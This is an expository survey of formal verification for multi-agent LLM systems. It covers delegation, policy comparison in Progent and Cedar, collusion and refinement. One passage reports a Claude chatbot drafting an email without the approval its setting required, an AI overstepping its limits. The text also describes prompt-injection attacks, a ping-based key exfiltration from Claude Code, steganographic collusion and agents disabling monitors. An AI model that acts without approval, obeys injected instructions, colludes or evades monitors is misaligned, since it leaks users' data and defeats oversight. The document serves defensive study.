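### Deriving every agent's program from one protocol

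One way to check a message protocol is to model each agent as a communicating automaton, which sends and receives messages through queues, and search the agents' joint states. Another way is to use session types, which describe the permitted order of messages as a type. A program can derive each participant's part from one global description.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a related method that avoids searching the joint states. A developer writes one global workflow that specifies who sends what to whom, and which agent decides at each branch or loop. A program called ZipperGen then derives a local program for each agent. Calls to a language model appear as functions with known types but unpredictable results.

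In one example, a Planner writes a plan and decides whether a human Reviewer should see it. In either case, the plan also goes to an Executor. The Reviewer's critique and the Executor's result both go to an Orchestrator, which writes a summary. Suppose the Orchestrator processes whichever message arrives first. If the Executor is faster than the Reviewer, the Orchestrator takes the result before the critique, and the run can no longer finish as the workflow prescribes. ZipperGen prevents this by making the Planner send its choice to the Orchestrator, which then waits for a critique only if one is coming.

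Bollig and colleagues proved that, apart from these extra control messages, the local programs produce exactly the complete runs the workflow allows. They also proved that the agents never deadlock, meaning every partial run can still be completed. The proof assistant Lean checked the results. The method also covers plans made during the run. A language model only has to write a valid global workflow, and ZipperGen derives the local programs from it.

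The guarantee has the same form as `AG EF end`, which means that the end always remains reachable. It doesn't ensure that the run ever ends, because an agent that controls a loop may keep repeating it. It also doesn't make the workflow itself safe. In the example, the workflow permits the Executor to carry out the plan before the Reviewer has read it. A developer who wants approval before execution has to write that order into the workflow, and the local programs will then preserve it.

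### Delegating without adding rights

Suppose the company adds a Manager that delegates some of its rights, and the Reader delegates one of them further:

| Agent | Rights | Received from |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | read records, write summaries, send email | the company |
| Reader | read records, write summaries | Manager |
| Summarizer | write summaries | Reader |

A simple delegation protocol has four steps:

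1. An agent asks to pass on certain rights, with any conditions on their use.
2. Ordinary code compares the request with the agent's own grant. It refuses if the request includes a right the agent lacks or drops a condition.
3. Otherwise, the code signs a new grant.
4. Before each tool call, the code checks the whole chain of grants.

If the Reader tries to give the Summarizer the right to send email, the code refuses, because the Reader doesn't have that right. The property is

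`G (delegates(a, b, r) ⇒ holds(a, r))`

Whenever agent a delegates right r to agent b, a must hold r itself. This is a safety property, and a checker can verify it while treating the language model as an oracle, because ordinary code makes the decision.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of any length. Each grant is no wider than the one before it, so no grant is wider than the first. The proof requires that no tool call can bypass the check. The paper describes an implementation, cA2A, whose developers tested such checks on 5,400 generated chains. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

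The comparison in step 2 is easy for plain lists of rights. For conditions such as "only in the EU", somebody has to define which grants count as narrower, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this definition depends on the domain.

The formula covers only the moment of delegation. If the company later withdraws the Reader's rights, the Summarizer should lose its right too. *AGENTCAP* (2026) therefore checks every link for revocation and never relies on an earlier verdict. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds limits that can only decrease along the chain, including limits on chain length, irreversible effects and computing cost.

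Such limits can fail in ways that the property doesn't cover. In Sikaroudi's Concordat library, an agent that hands over work also gives the receiver part of its budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over −100 tool calls and gain 100. A rule that the receiver's budget must not exceed the giver's would have allowed this, because the extra budget went to the giver. Sikaroudi fixed the error in the next version.

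Even perfect control of rights doesn't stop the original leak, because the Manager could properly give the Reader the right to read records and the Mailer the right to send email. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that if agents may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent every leak. The company therefore also needs a check on the data itself, such as the Reader's private and public marks.

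### Acting on outdated information

Agents can also interfere with each other through shared data. In an example from Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, so the first agent books a flight for the wrong day.

Database designers have long known about similar faults. Language models make them harder to avoid because a response can take seconds or minutes, and because an email or a payment is harder to undo than a database entry.

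Khan defined four faults in TLA+, the language of the temporal logic of actions:

| Fault | What happens | How Khan tested prevention |
|---|---|---|
| stale generation | an agent acts on a value that another agent changed in the meantime | with language models |
| causal cascade | an agent's work stands although it relied on work that another agent cancelled | with language models |
| tool-effect reordering | an agent's actions take effect in the wrong order | scripted runs |
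| phantom tool | an agent calls a tool that disappeared after the agent chose it | scripted runs |

A model checker found an example of each fault in models with at most two agents, two shared values and four operations. These faults can also occur in larger groups, because the extra agents can stay idle. But larger groups can also have faults that smaller ones don't, so finding no fault in a small model is little evidence that a larger one has none.

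Khan then used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to verify code that detects and prevents the faults. For three of the faults, the detector reports a fault exactly when the recorded history contains one. For causal cascades, it may also raise false alarms, because an ordinary log doesn't record which operations depended on cancelled work.

Two of the three systems that Khan built to prevent stale generation always do so. One locks shared data while an agent works, and the other checks whether the data has changed before saving. The third is guaranteed to prevent stale generation only if every operation writes something. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking before saving added much less, with about 8% more tokens in one workload.

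In tests with language models, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce such results, so the rates don't show how common the fault is in practice. A fault in deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance, is better evidence that such faults matter. It could let one update silently overwrite another. Khan reproduced it with the project's own test and verified a formal version of the fix.

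An outdated value doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Khan measured how often the fresh value would have changed an agent's decision and found rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the agent's role. The proofs rule out a pattern in the history, whether or not that pattern would have done any harm.

### Threats at the level of the group

Many other threats are harder to define. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists ten kinds but doesn't give formulas for them, so the properties in the last column are suggestions, and each covers only part of the threat.

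| Threat | Example | Possible formal property |
|---|---|---|
| privacy and information integrity | a summary reveals private data | secret inputs don't affect public outputs |
| collusion and exfiltration | agents hide messages in ordinary text | no small coalition can force a leak |
| exploitation | one agent uses up shared resources | each agent stays within a quota |
| swarm attacks | many agents overwhelm a service | total requests per minute stay below a limit |
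| heterogeneous attacks | agents split a harmful task between models | their pooled capabilities reach nothing forbidden |
| oversight attacks | agents disable or evade their monitor | no coalition can alter the monitor or its logs |
| cascade attacks | malicious instructions spread from agent to agent | one compromised agent can affect at most k others |
| conflict and social dilemmas | competing agents exhaust a common resource | the resource never falls below a minimum |
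| physical attacks | one robot sends false positions to its fleet | robots keep their distance despite bounded sensor errors |
| sociotechnical threats | many agents manipulate public opinion | no adequate formula |

Quotas and request limits are the easiest of these to check, because ordinary code can count requests. The property for heterogeneous attacks covers only the capabilities on its list. In one experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, an attacker combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards no longer worked. Together they produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while each model alone succeeded in under 3%. To catch this attack, a verifier would need to have listed "write complex code" and "comply with harmful requests" as separate capabilities.

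Monitoring can't catch every hidden message, because agents that share a secret key can hide messages in text that is statistically indistinguishable from harmless text. Paraphrasing every message disrupts some of these hidden channels, but it can also disrupt useful work. In a test with agents that write small computer games, one paraphrasing method reduced the number of fully successful games from 15 out of 50 to 4, another reduced it to 3, and some hidden channels survived.

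Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what agents can do, so that harm stays bounded even if nobody notices the collusion. Coalition logic is well suited to checking such limits. The requirement `⟨⟨everyone except C⟩⟩ G ¬leaked` must hold even if the members of C coordinate perfectly. If it also holds when they can see the whole state, a secret channel gives them no further advantage.

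### Measuring collusion

A coalition check shows what agents could do together, but not whether they would. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested this with agents that scheduled meetings, assigned software tasks or transferred hospital patients. Each combination of choices had a known score for every agent. An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. A coalition's advantage is

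`average regret of outsiders − average regret of members`

If the outsiders' average regret is 0.3 and the members' is 0.1, the advantage is 0.2. A language model also read the agents' messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of 19 models, while the message rating rose by a point or more with only two. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign of hidden collusion. The evidence is weak, because if the channel had no effect, chance alone would still raise the advantage for about half the models. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more room to communicate. In one of their examples, the two agents only divide up tasks to avoid duplicates.

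When the pair was told to maximize its own reward, both measures rose with 15 of the 19 models. Across models, however, the two measures were almost unrelated. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose ordinary actions. An auditor who reads only the messages could therefore raise false alarms and miss real collusion.

In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their goals more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. A coalition check could identify such powerful agents before deployment. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared data both reduced collusion significantly. The measurements require knowing the score for every choice and who belongs to the coalition, which a company may not know.

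### Choosing the answer most agents support

Another defence is to give the same task to several agents. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies systems in which a manager agent combines the answers, some of which may come from malicious agents. Attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases when the manager used existing ways of combining answers.

Wang, Chen and Gong's method, SecMAS, converts each agent's answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selects the answer most similar to a sufficiently large subset of the others. If most of the agents are honest, their answers should resemble one another more than they resemble those of malicious agents. They proved a lower limit on how similar the selected answer is to the correct one, and an upper limit on how similar it is to the answer an attacker wants. SecMAS withstood every attack in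 their tests, including attacks designed specifically against it, and worked about as well as other methods when there was no attack.

"Send the record" and "do not send the record" share most of their words but have opposite consequences, and a numerical comparison may not separate such answers well. The assumption of an honest majority can also fail all at once, because one manipulated email may mislead every agent that runs on the same language model.

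### What tests and proofs each miss

Sikaroudi's experiment with Concordat shows the difference between the two kinds of evidence, although it involved only one agent at a time. Concordat enforces a protocol by giving the language model only the tools that the current state allows. In 50 airline tasks, simulated customers first refused to confirm a change and told the agent to "just do it". The protocol withheld the tools for changing bookings until a customer said yes. With GPT-4.1, a standard agent made changes without that yes in 13 of the 50 tasks, while the Concordat agent never did.

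The result for Concordat was certain in advance, because the same test for a "yes" controlled the tools and counted the violations. But the experiment also showed a problem that a proof about the protocol would not have revealed. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the Concordat agent failed in 13 runs in which the standard agent succeeded. In 11 of them, it gave up and transferred the customer to a human, which the protocol allowed.

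Tests can also miss faults. In the first set of runs with Haiku, the standard agent made a change without permission in 13 tasks. The benchmark gave full marks to 8 of them because it checked only the final database, which was correct. Even a well-designed test can miss rare faults. Khan's system prevented causal cascades in all 120 sessions with cancelled plans, but that result alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. The proof rules out these cascades in every run, provided that its assumptions hold.

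A proof that treats the language model as an oracle also still holds after a model update, while tests of the agents' behaviour can become out of date. But the proof depends on the code and rules around the model, so the company has to check again whenever an administrator edits them.

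## Comparing two policies formally

When an administrator edits the Mailer's permission policy, the company can usually keep its earlier results without repeating the joint check if the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade. Reading the two policies side by side is an unreliable way to check this. Suppose the Mailer may write only to addresses that match the pattern `.*@company\.com`, which means any text followed by "@company.com". An administrator accidentally drops the @ sign while tidying the rule, leaving `.*company\.com`. Colleagues' addresses still pass, but so does `eve@notcompany.com`, and a quick test with a few outside addresses would probably miss the error. An SMT solver can search all possible addresses at once and return one that the new policy allows and the old one forbade.

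### From rules to formulas

*Progent*, which Shi, He and colleagues first posted in April 2025 and have since revised, applies this idea to agents' tool calls. Progent checks each call against the forbid rules for that tool, then against the allow rules, and blocks a call that matches neither. The allowed set of a policy P contains every call that P lets through unchanged:

`A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }`

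Here P(c) is what policy P returns for call c, which is c itself if P allows the call and the fallback if P blocks it. A new policy P′ narrows P if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Otherwise it is an expansion, because it allows at least one call that P blocks. If P′ allows exactly the same calls as P, it counts as a narrowing.

The allowed sets are usually infinite, since the text of a message can be anything, so a program can't compare them call by call. Progent instead turns each policy into a formula for each tool. For argument values v, the formula Φ(v) is true if no forbid rule for the tool matches v and at least one allow rule does. The solver then looks for values that satisfy

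`Φ_new(v) ∧ ¬Φ_old(v)`

If it finds none for any tool, the new policy is a narrowing. If it finds some, they form a concrete call that the new policy allows and the old one forbids.

The number of rules is a poor guide to which policy permits more. An extra allow rule changes nothing if another rule already covers the same calls, and deleting a forbid rule adds permissions only where an allow rule matches the same calls.

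### The Slack example in both directions

In the running example of *Progent*, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so a language model proposes a second policy that allows three more tools, including one that can send Slack messages to anyone. After the agent looks up the account's name, "alice", the model proposes a third policy that allows Slack messages only to alice.

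To compare the third policy with the second, the solver looks for a Slack message that satisfies `to = "alice"` and that the second policy forbids. The second policy forbids no Slack messages, so there isn't one, and the change is a narrowing. In the opposite direction, the solver needs a message that the second policy allows and the third forbids. It could return this call, though any recipient other than alice would do:

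`send_slack_msg(to="bob", body="")`

Going back from the third policy to the second would therefore be an expansion.

One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. If the instruction fools the language model into proposing a rule that allows this, the solver finds a `send_email` call that the old policy blocked but the new one allows, so the change has to wait for approval.

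Two policies can also overlap without either containing the other:

| Old recipients | New recipients | Recipient in the solver's call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone | alice | none | narrowing |
| alice | anyone | bob | expansion |
| alice, bob | alice, carol | carol | expansion |
| alice | alice | none | narrowing |

The change in the third row removes bob but adds carol, so it is an expansion under the formal definition. The overview in *Progent* loosely describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls, which would miss this case. The algorithm follows the formal definition, which is the right choice because the agent gains a recipient that nobody has approved.

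Progent treats such a change as a whole. If the approver rejects it, the old policy stays in force and the agent can still write to bob. A system could instead immediately apply the intersection of the two policies, which leaves only alice and is always a narrowing, and then ask the approver about carol separately.

### Permissions that shrink without approval

During a task, Progent updates the policy in a loop:

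1. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content.
2. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the current policy.
3. After each call, a language model decides whether the policy may need an update. It doesn't see the result of the call at this point, so hidden instructions in that result can't influence the decision.
4. If an update may be needed, the language model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
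5. The solver compares the two policies. A narrowing takes effect immediately, and an expansion needs approval.

Every policy that takes effect without the user's approval allows a subset of what the previous one allowed, so the allowed set can't grow between approvals, however badly an attacker has misled the language model. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The guarantee doesn't protect a user who approves a harmful expansion.

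An organization can also add fixed rules that apply to every task. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules allow alone, but this doesn't follow from their algorithm. If the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the current task's policy decides. In one of their tests, the fixed rules allowed only read-only tools, and the task policies had to add any tool that sends messages or moves money. The algorithm does ensure that no task policy can override a fixed rule that forbids or allows a call. Monotonic confinement also still holds, because narrowing the task policy never enlarges the combined set of allowed calls.

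### Attacks on agents with Progent

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in data such as emails and web pages, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. In ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

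These results do not test monotonic confinement, because the experiment automatically approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. They also tried other settings on AgentDojo:

| How the system handled policies | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| no Progent | 39.9% |
| initial policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| every expansion denied | slightly under 1.0% |
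| a person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The initial policy alone prevented about 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Updates helped further even when every expansion was accepted, because they also narrow the policy, as in the change to alice. The solver's verdicts accounted for only the last percentage point. The 0% in the last row assumes a reviewer who refuses unrestricted money transfers and recognizes malicious addresses.

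Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a user could review every expansion without facing constant requests. Attackers who aimed hidden instructions at the policy updates succeeded only slightly more often.

Some attacks use tool calls that the task requires. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo tasks in which the attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule about tool calls could distinguish the attack from the task. Most failures in ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of useful ones. The attack rate in ASB fell to zero with handwritten rules.

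They also tested a group of one coordinator and six specialists, which handled user profiles, office work, Slack, banking, travel and the web. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it, and the group completed a similar share of its tasks either way. All seven agents shared one policy, so any specialist could make any call that the policy allowed. A shared policy suited the test because all the agents worked for the same user, but the test didn't measure how well a separate policy for each agent would work.

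### Origins in cloud access control

Companies had the same problem with people and programs that use cloud services. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) traces SMT-based policy comparison to Zelkova, Amazon's analyser of cloud access policies, and to similar tools for XACML, an older policy language.

Cedar, a more recent language for access policies, works much like Progent. It allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. To compare two sets of Cedar policies, a compiler builds a formula that is true if one set allows a request that the other denies. If a solver finds a solution, it returns a concrete request and the data about users and resources for which the two sets differ. If there is no solution, the sets are equivalent (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024).

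Cedar's designers limited the language so that this comparison always works. According to *Cedar* (2024), the translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, so the comparison misses no differences, reports no false ones and always reaches an answer. No earlier authorization language had all three properties. Progent's rules can contain regular expressions and conditions on the length of lists, and general-purpose solvers sometimes cannot decide such formulas. When a solver returns "unknown", a cautious system would treat the change as an expansion.

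The same inclusion test can compare a policy with its requirements. *AutoCedar* describes a system in which a person or a language model first approves small statements of what the policy should do. From these the system calculates floors, which are sets of requests that the policy has to allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A language model then writes the policy, and a solver checks that

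`floor ⊆ A(P) ⊆ ceiling`

If the old policy stays within a ceiling, any narrowing of it does too, but a narrowing can fall below a floor. A policy that blocks everything is a narrowing of every other policy, so without a floor the comparison would accept a useless Mailer.

### Systems in which policies can only narrow

Some systems combine policies in a way that makes comparing them unnecessary. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint outside the agent that every tool call and response must pass through. The data owner sets the maximum access, and a second policy for each agent can only reduce it. Suppose the owner lets agents list up to 100 issues at a time from any project in an issue tracker. If an agent's policy specifies one project and a limit of 50, both restrictions apply. If it specifies a limit of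 200, the limit stays at 100.

Millstone and colleagues proved that an agent's policy can never widen the owner's maximum and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The proofs require the platform to identify each agent reliably, without using anything the agent writes, and to send every call through the checkpoint. A new permit rule in the owner's policy can still add permissions.

The checkpoint also removes protected data from responses before the agent reads them. In 3,621 trials with simulated business software, the share in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through, fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share of trials with useful work and no leak rose by about 22 percentage points. In four trials, the agent's answer contained a protected value that it had never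 received but had pieced together from other information, which limiting the agent's calls does not prevent.

In a group, the checkpoint can apply the right policy only if it knows which agent is making each call, and it doesn't control the messages agents send one another. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) address the case where one agent calls another. The called agent works under the restrictions of both: the stricter security profile, only the tools that both may use, the smaller budget, and any required human approvals. If the caller may use email and the calendar, and the called agent may use email and the customer database, only email remains available.

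Their system completed 86.9% of tasks and intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, so about one in twenty went through. Combining policies correctly is therefore not enough if the system fails to recognize some violations when they happen.

### Narrowing every agent in a group

If harm depends only on the agents' pooled capabilities, restricting each agent to a subset of its capabilities keeps a safe group safe. In Spera's model, the new pool is a subset of the old one, and every subset of a safe pool is safe. The company can therefore compare each agent's new policy with its old one separately, and the work grows in proportion to the number of agents.

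An expansion for one agent can also leave the group's pool unchanged. If the company moves a permission from the Mailer to the Reader, the Reader's new policy is an expansion, but the two agents together have the same permissions as before. To test the pool directly, a program can join the agents' formulas with "or" and use the solver to check whether the new pool allows any call that the old one did not.

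This comparison is enough only if the whole pool was safe to begin with. The Reader, the Mailer and the Approver can leak a record if all three act together, and the company relies on no pair being able to. Suppose an administrator moves the right to approve emails from the Approver to the Mailer. The pool hasn't changed, but the Reader and the Mailer together now contain the minimal unsafe set and can leak a record without a third agent. The separate comparison detects this because the Mailer has gained a permission.

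Joint transition systems behave similarly. If the company checked every choice that the agents' permissions allow and found no leak, removing some of those choices can't create a leak.

Narrowing is dangerous when the group relies on something an agent does. Suppose an Auditor watches outgoing email and calls the `raise_alarm` tool when it sees a customer record, and ordinary code then stops the email. Removing this tool from the Auditor's policy is a narrowing because the Auditor can do less than before, so Progent would apply the update without approval. An attacker who can influence the language model that writes the updates could therefore disable the alarm without requesting any new permission.

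The Gate has the same weakness. If it loses the action "hold", it has fewer permissions, but the Reader and the Mailer can then force a leak. Losing a right to read can also make the system less safe. A Reader that uses a list of confidential customers to decide which records to mark private may mark them wrongly once it loses access to the list.

The company can protect such actions with a floor, a requirement that the Auditor's policy always allow `raise_alarm`. In Progent, a fixed rule that allows the tool would have this effect, since no task policy can override it. The floor keeps the alarm available, but whether the Auditor uses it depends on its behaviour policy.

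### Replacing an agent without a new joint proof

A new version of an agent refines the old one if others can observe it doing only things the old one could also have done. Every joint run with the new agent then looks to the others like a joint run with the old one. So if a safety property depends only on what the others can observe, and no run with the old agent violates it, no run with the new agent does either.

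The Reader that always marks records private has a new version, which writes a summary of each record before handing it over. To show that the new version refines the old one, a program matches each new state to an old state and each new step to an old step. The new state "summary ready" corresponds to the old state "record open", and each of the other two states corresponds to the same state in the old version.

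| From | Action | To | Matching step of the old Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| no record open | open | record open | open |
| record open | summarize | summary ready | none needed |
| record open | close | no record open | close |
| summary ready | hand over as private | record open | hand over as private |

The step "summarize" needs no match because it is private and the Mailer can't observe it. The new Reader never takes "hand over as public", so the Mailer still can't leak a record. The company doesn't have to examine the Mailer again.

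The extra step could break a property that uses X, the operator for "in the next step", because it may delay other events by one step. The property `G ¬leaked` doesn't depend on such timing. For finite agents, a program can find a matching of this kind, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of states. Comparing the two sets of runs directly is PSPACE-complete, but it can succeed for some pairs of agents that have no such matching.

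Refinement can be stricter than the company needs. Suppose another new Reader also files a copy of each summary in an internal archive that the other agents can use. The old Reader never did this, so the new one doesn't refine it. But the joint proof relied only on the guarantee that the Reader never hands over a record as public. If the new Reader satisfies that contract and nothing in the archive can reach the Mailer, the proof still holds. In general, a replacement must assume no more about its surroundings than the old agent did and guarantee at least as much.

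An agent that does nothing refines every other agent, just as an empty permission policy narrows every other policy, so a silent Auditor would pass a refinement check. When the joint proof relies on an action, the replacement must also preserve that action. For a defender such as the Gate, the new version must be able to force every outcome that the proof needs the old one to force. Alternating simulation, a stricter kind of matching, can check this by comparing what the two versions can achieve against every response from the other agents.

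A proof that treats a language model as an oracle covers every new model under the same permission policy. If a proof instead relies on how a particular model tends to behave, there is usually no table of transitions to compare.

Trained controllers are difficult for a similar reason. Farooq and Iqbal used a bound to carry results from decision trees to drones' neural networks, and the same bound would also work between an old network and a new one. Suppose a retrained network disagrees with the old one in one decision out of a thousand. Over 200 steps, the bound on a single drone's collision probability rises by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, so a collision limit of 1% would have to be checked again for the new network.

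### A correct comparison of two wrong policies

The solver compares two policies only with each other, so it can't detect a mistake that they share. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack that exploited a gap in the policy of the coding agent Claude Code. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a file told the agent to read secret keys and ping a computer whose name contained them. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker. If an administrator had tightened every other rule and left `ping` alone, the solver would have correctly reported a narrowing.

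The vocabulary of the rules can also be wrong. Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a musician who shares an unreleased album with her band. If the policy records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. No later check can tell her band from another from that role alone, so someone has to notice the problem when reviewing the vocabulary.

Reviewing each requirement separately reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In 200 test cases with a reference policy, Vatsa and colleagues obtained a policy equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policy directly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists verifying that a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem.

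### Who checks the enforcement code?

Comparing policies is useful only if the software enforces the policy that the solver examined. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems, including Progent, that let users set permissions for their agents and were available by early summer 2026. Eleven had policies with a formal basis, but none had formally verified enforcement code. They argue that this code is worth verifying because it is a small part of an agent and protects against errors in the rest.

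They also tried five commercial agents and found a case where the behaviour appeared not to match the setting. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Comparing two versions of that setting would not have revealed the mismatch.

Enforcement can also fail because a call never reaches the code that checks it. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its external tools. This requires no changes to the agent, but Progent then can't control tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools too by inserting Progent into the agent's code. Millstone and colleagues proved their guarantees for a mathematical model and then tested whether the code behaved like the model, which can reveal differences but can't rule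 them out.

Full verification used to take experts years, but it now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for automated testing, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, so people who rely on the proofs have to trust the proof checker and examine the statements it checked.

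Those statements cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. They establish that the programs finish without a crash or memory error. A policy checker could satisfy the same property and still let through every call it should block.

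Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification. For a system like Progent, the specification would need to require that every tool call that runs is in A(P) for the policy P in force at that moment, that no call can reach a tool by another route, and that the solver's verdict determines whether an update takes effect.

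## Reporting verification results to the people who rely on them

Most people who rely on a verification result never see the model or the proof. A manager at the company might get a single line, "Reader and Mailer: verified". From that line, the manager can't tell whether the verifiers checked the two agents together, which versions they checked, or what they assumed about the rest of the office.

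### What a result has to include

A usable verification record includes the property, the agents, the coalition, the assumptions, the verdict, the kind of evidence, and a certificate or counterexample. The table shows one verification record for the revised agents, whose Reader marks every customer record private, and one for the original agents. The version numbers are invented.

| Entry | Pass | Failure |
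|---|---|---|
| Property in words | no customer record ever leaves the company | no customer record ever leaves the company |
| Property in logic | `G ¬leaked` | `G ¬leaked` |
| Agents and versions | Reader 2.0, Mailer 2.0 | Reader 1.0, Mailer 1.0 |
| Coalition checked | both together | both together (each passes alone) |
| Assumptions | only the Reader can hand anything to the Mailer; "record" covers every form of customer data | the real agents can take the steps in the model |
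| Verdict and margin | holds in every run of the model; no probability, so no margin | fails after three steps |
| Kind of evidence | proof about the model; the assumptions are untested | a run of the model, not yet replayed on the real agents |
| Certificate or counterexample | the Mailer is always in "empty" or "holding private" | open, hand over, send |

"Agents and versions" should cover the code, the prompt, the language model and the permission policy, since a change to any of them might invalidate the result. The pass above still holds if the language model changes, but not if someone edits the code that sets and reads the marks. The coalition entry matters most when somebody checked only part of a group. An entry of "every pair" means that nobody has checked the Reader, the Mailer and the Approver together.

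The property needs both forms because people misread formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, and asked whether the formulas would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a capture-the-flag game. The participants, some of whom had used formal methods before, were right 45% of the time on average. They also tended to approve the specifications they were shown, so they did worst on faulty ones, which a reviewer most needs to catch. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studies misconceptions about LTL itself and points out that a tool will apply a misunderstood formula without warning.

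### Why "88.9% of properties" misleads

Farooq and Iqbal summarize their drone study as 88.9% of properties satisfied, or 16 of 18. Even if that count were right, the percentage would count a missed performance target the same as a broken collision limit. The drone team missed its targets for capturing everything in time and for taking different roles. A team that met both of those but collided too often and kept getting stuck would also score 88.9%. The abstract adds that the team met all five safety limits, but readers can easily quote the percentage without that.

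The score also depends on how someone divides the list of properties. If the collision limit were split into ten, one for each pair of the five drones, the same team would satisfy 25 of 27 properties, or 92.6%. When the study reports that another network met 14 of 18, readers can't tell from that count whether the collision limit is among the four failures.

The word "satisfied" also hides what kind of evidence there is. Further into the paper, Farooq and Iqbal state openly that their figures rest on approximations, and they don't claim that the results are safe upper limits. Two separate entries would be more useful than the percentage:

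- Collisions: 0.3% against a limit of 1%, a margin of 0.7 percentage points. This is an estimate for random starting cells, with no established worst case.
- All targets captured in time: 43.8% against a target of 50%, so 6.2 points short. This is a performance target, and it is also an estimate.

The study does report how much a result changes when an assumption changes, which many reports leave out. Without the random errors in the trees, the collision probability was 0.25% instead of 0.3%, and the verdict on every property stayed the same. A reader can therefore worry less about that assumption than about the estimated behaviour of the other drones.

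### Certificates for capabilities

A certificate lets someone recheck a verdict without repeating the whole search. For the closure model, Spera proposes the list of rules that fired, in order, together with the capabilities the agents started with. For the leak by the original Reader and Mailer, an auditor would check three steps:

1. Rule 1 needs "open records", which the Reader has. Add "record text".
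2. Rule 2 needs "record text", "pass text on" and "take text in", and all three are present. Add "loaded Mailer".
3. Rule 3 needs "loaded Mailer" and "send outside", and both are present. Add "leak".

This check takes six lookups. In general, checking a list of ℓ rules with at most k preconditions each takes time proportional to ℓ·k, and the list never contains more rules than the system does. Spera defines these certificates for permitted capabilities, but they work equally well for forbidden ones.

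For a safe verdict, the auditor can receive the finished closure, because a list of fired rules can't show that something is out of reach. If the Mailer loses "take text in", the closure contains the three remaining capabilities and "record text". The auditor confirms that the starting capabilities are in the set, that "leak" is not, and that no rule can add anything new. Rule 1 adds only "record text", which is already there, and rules 2 and 3 each lack a precondition.

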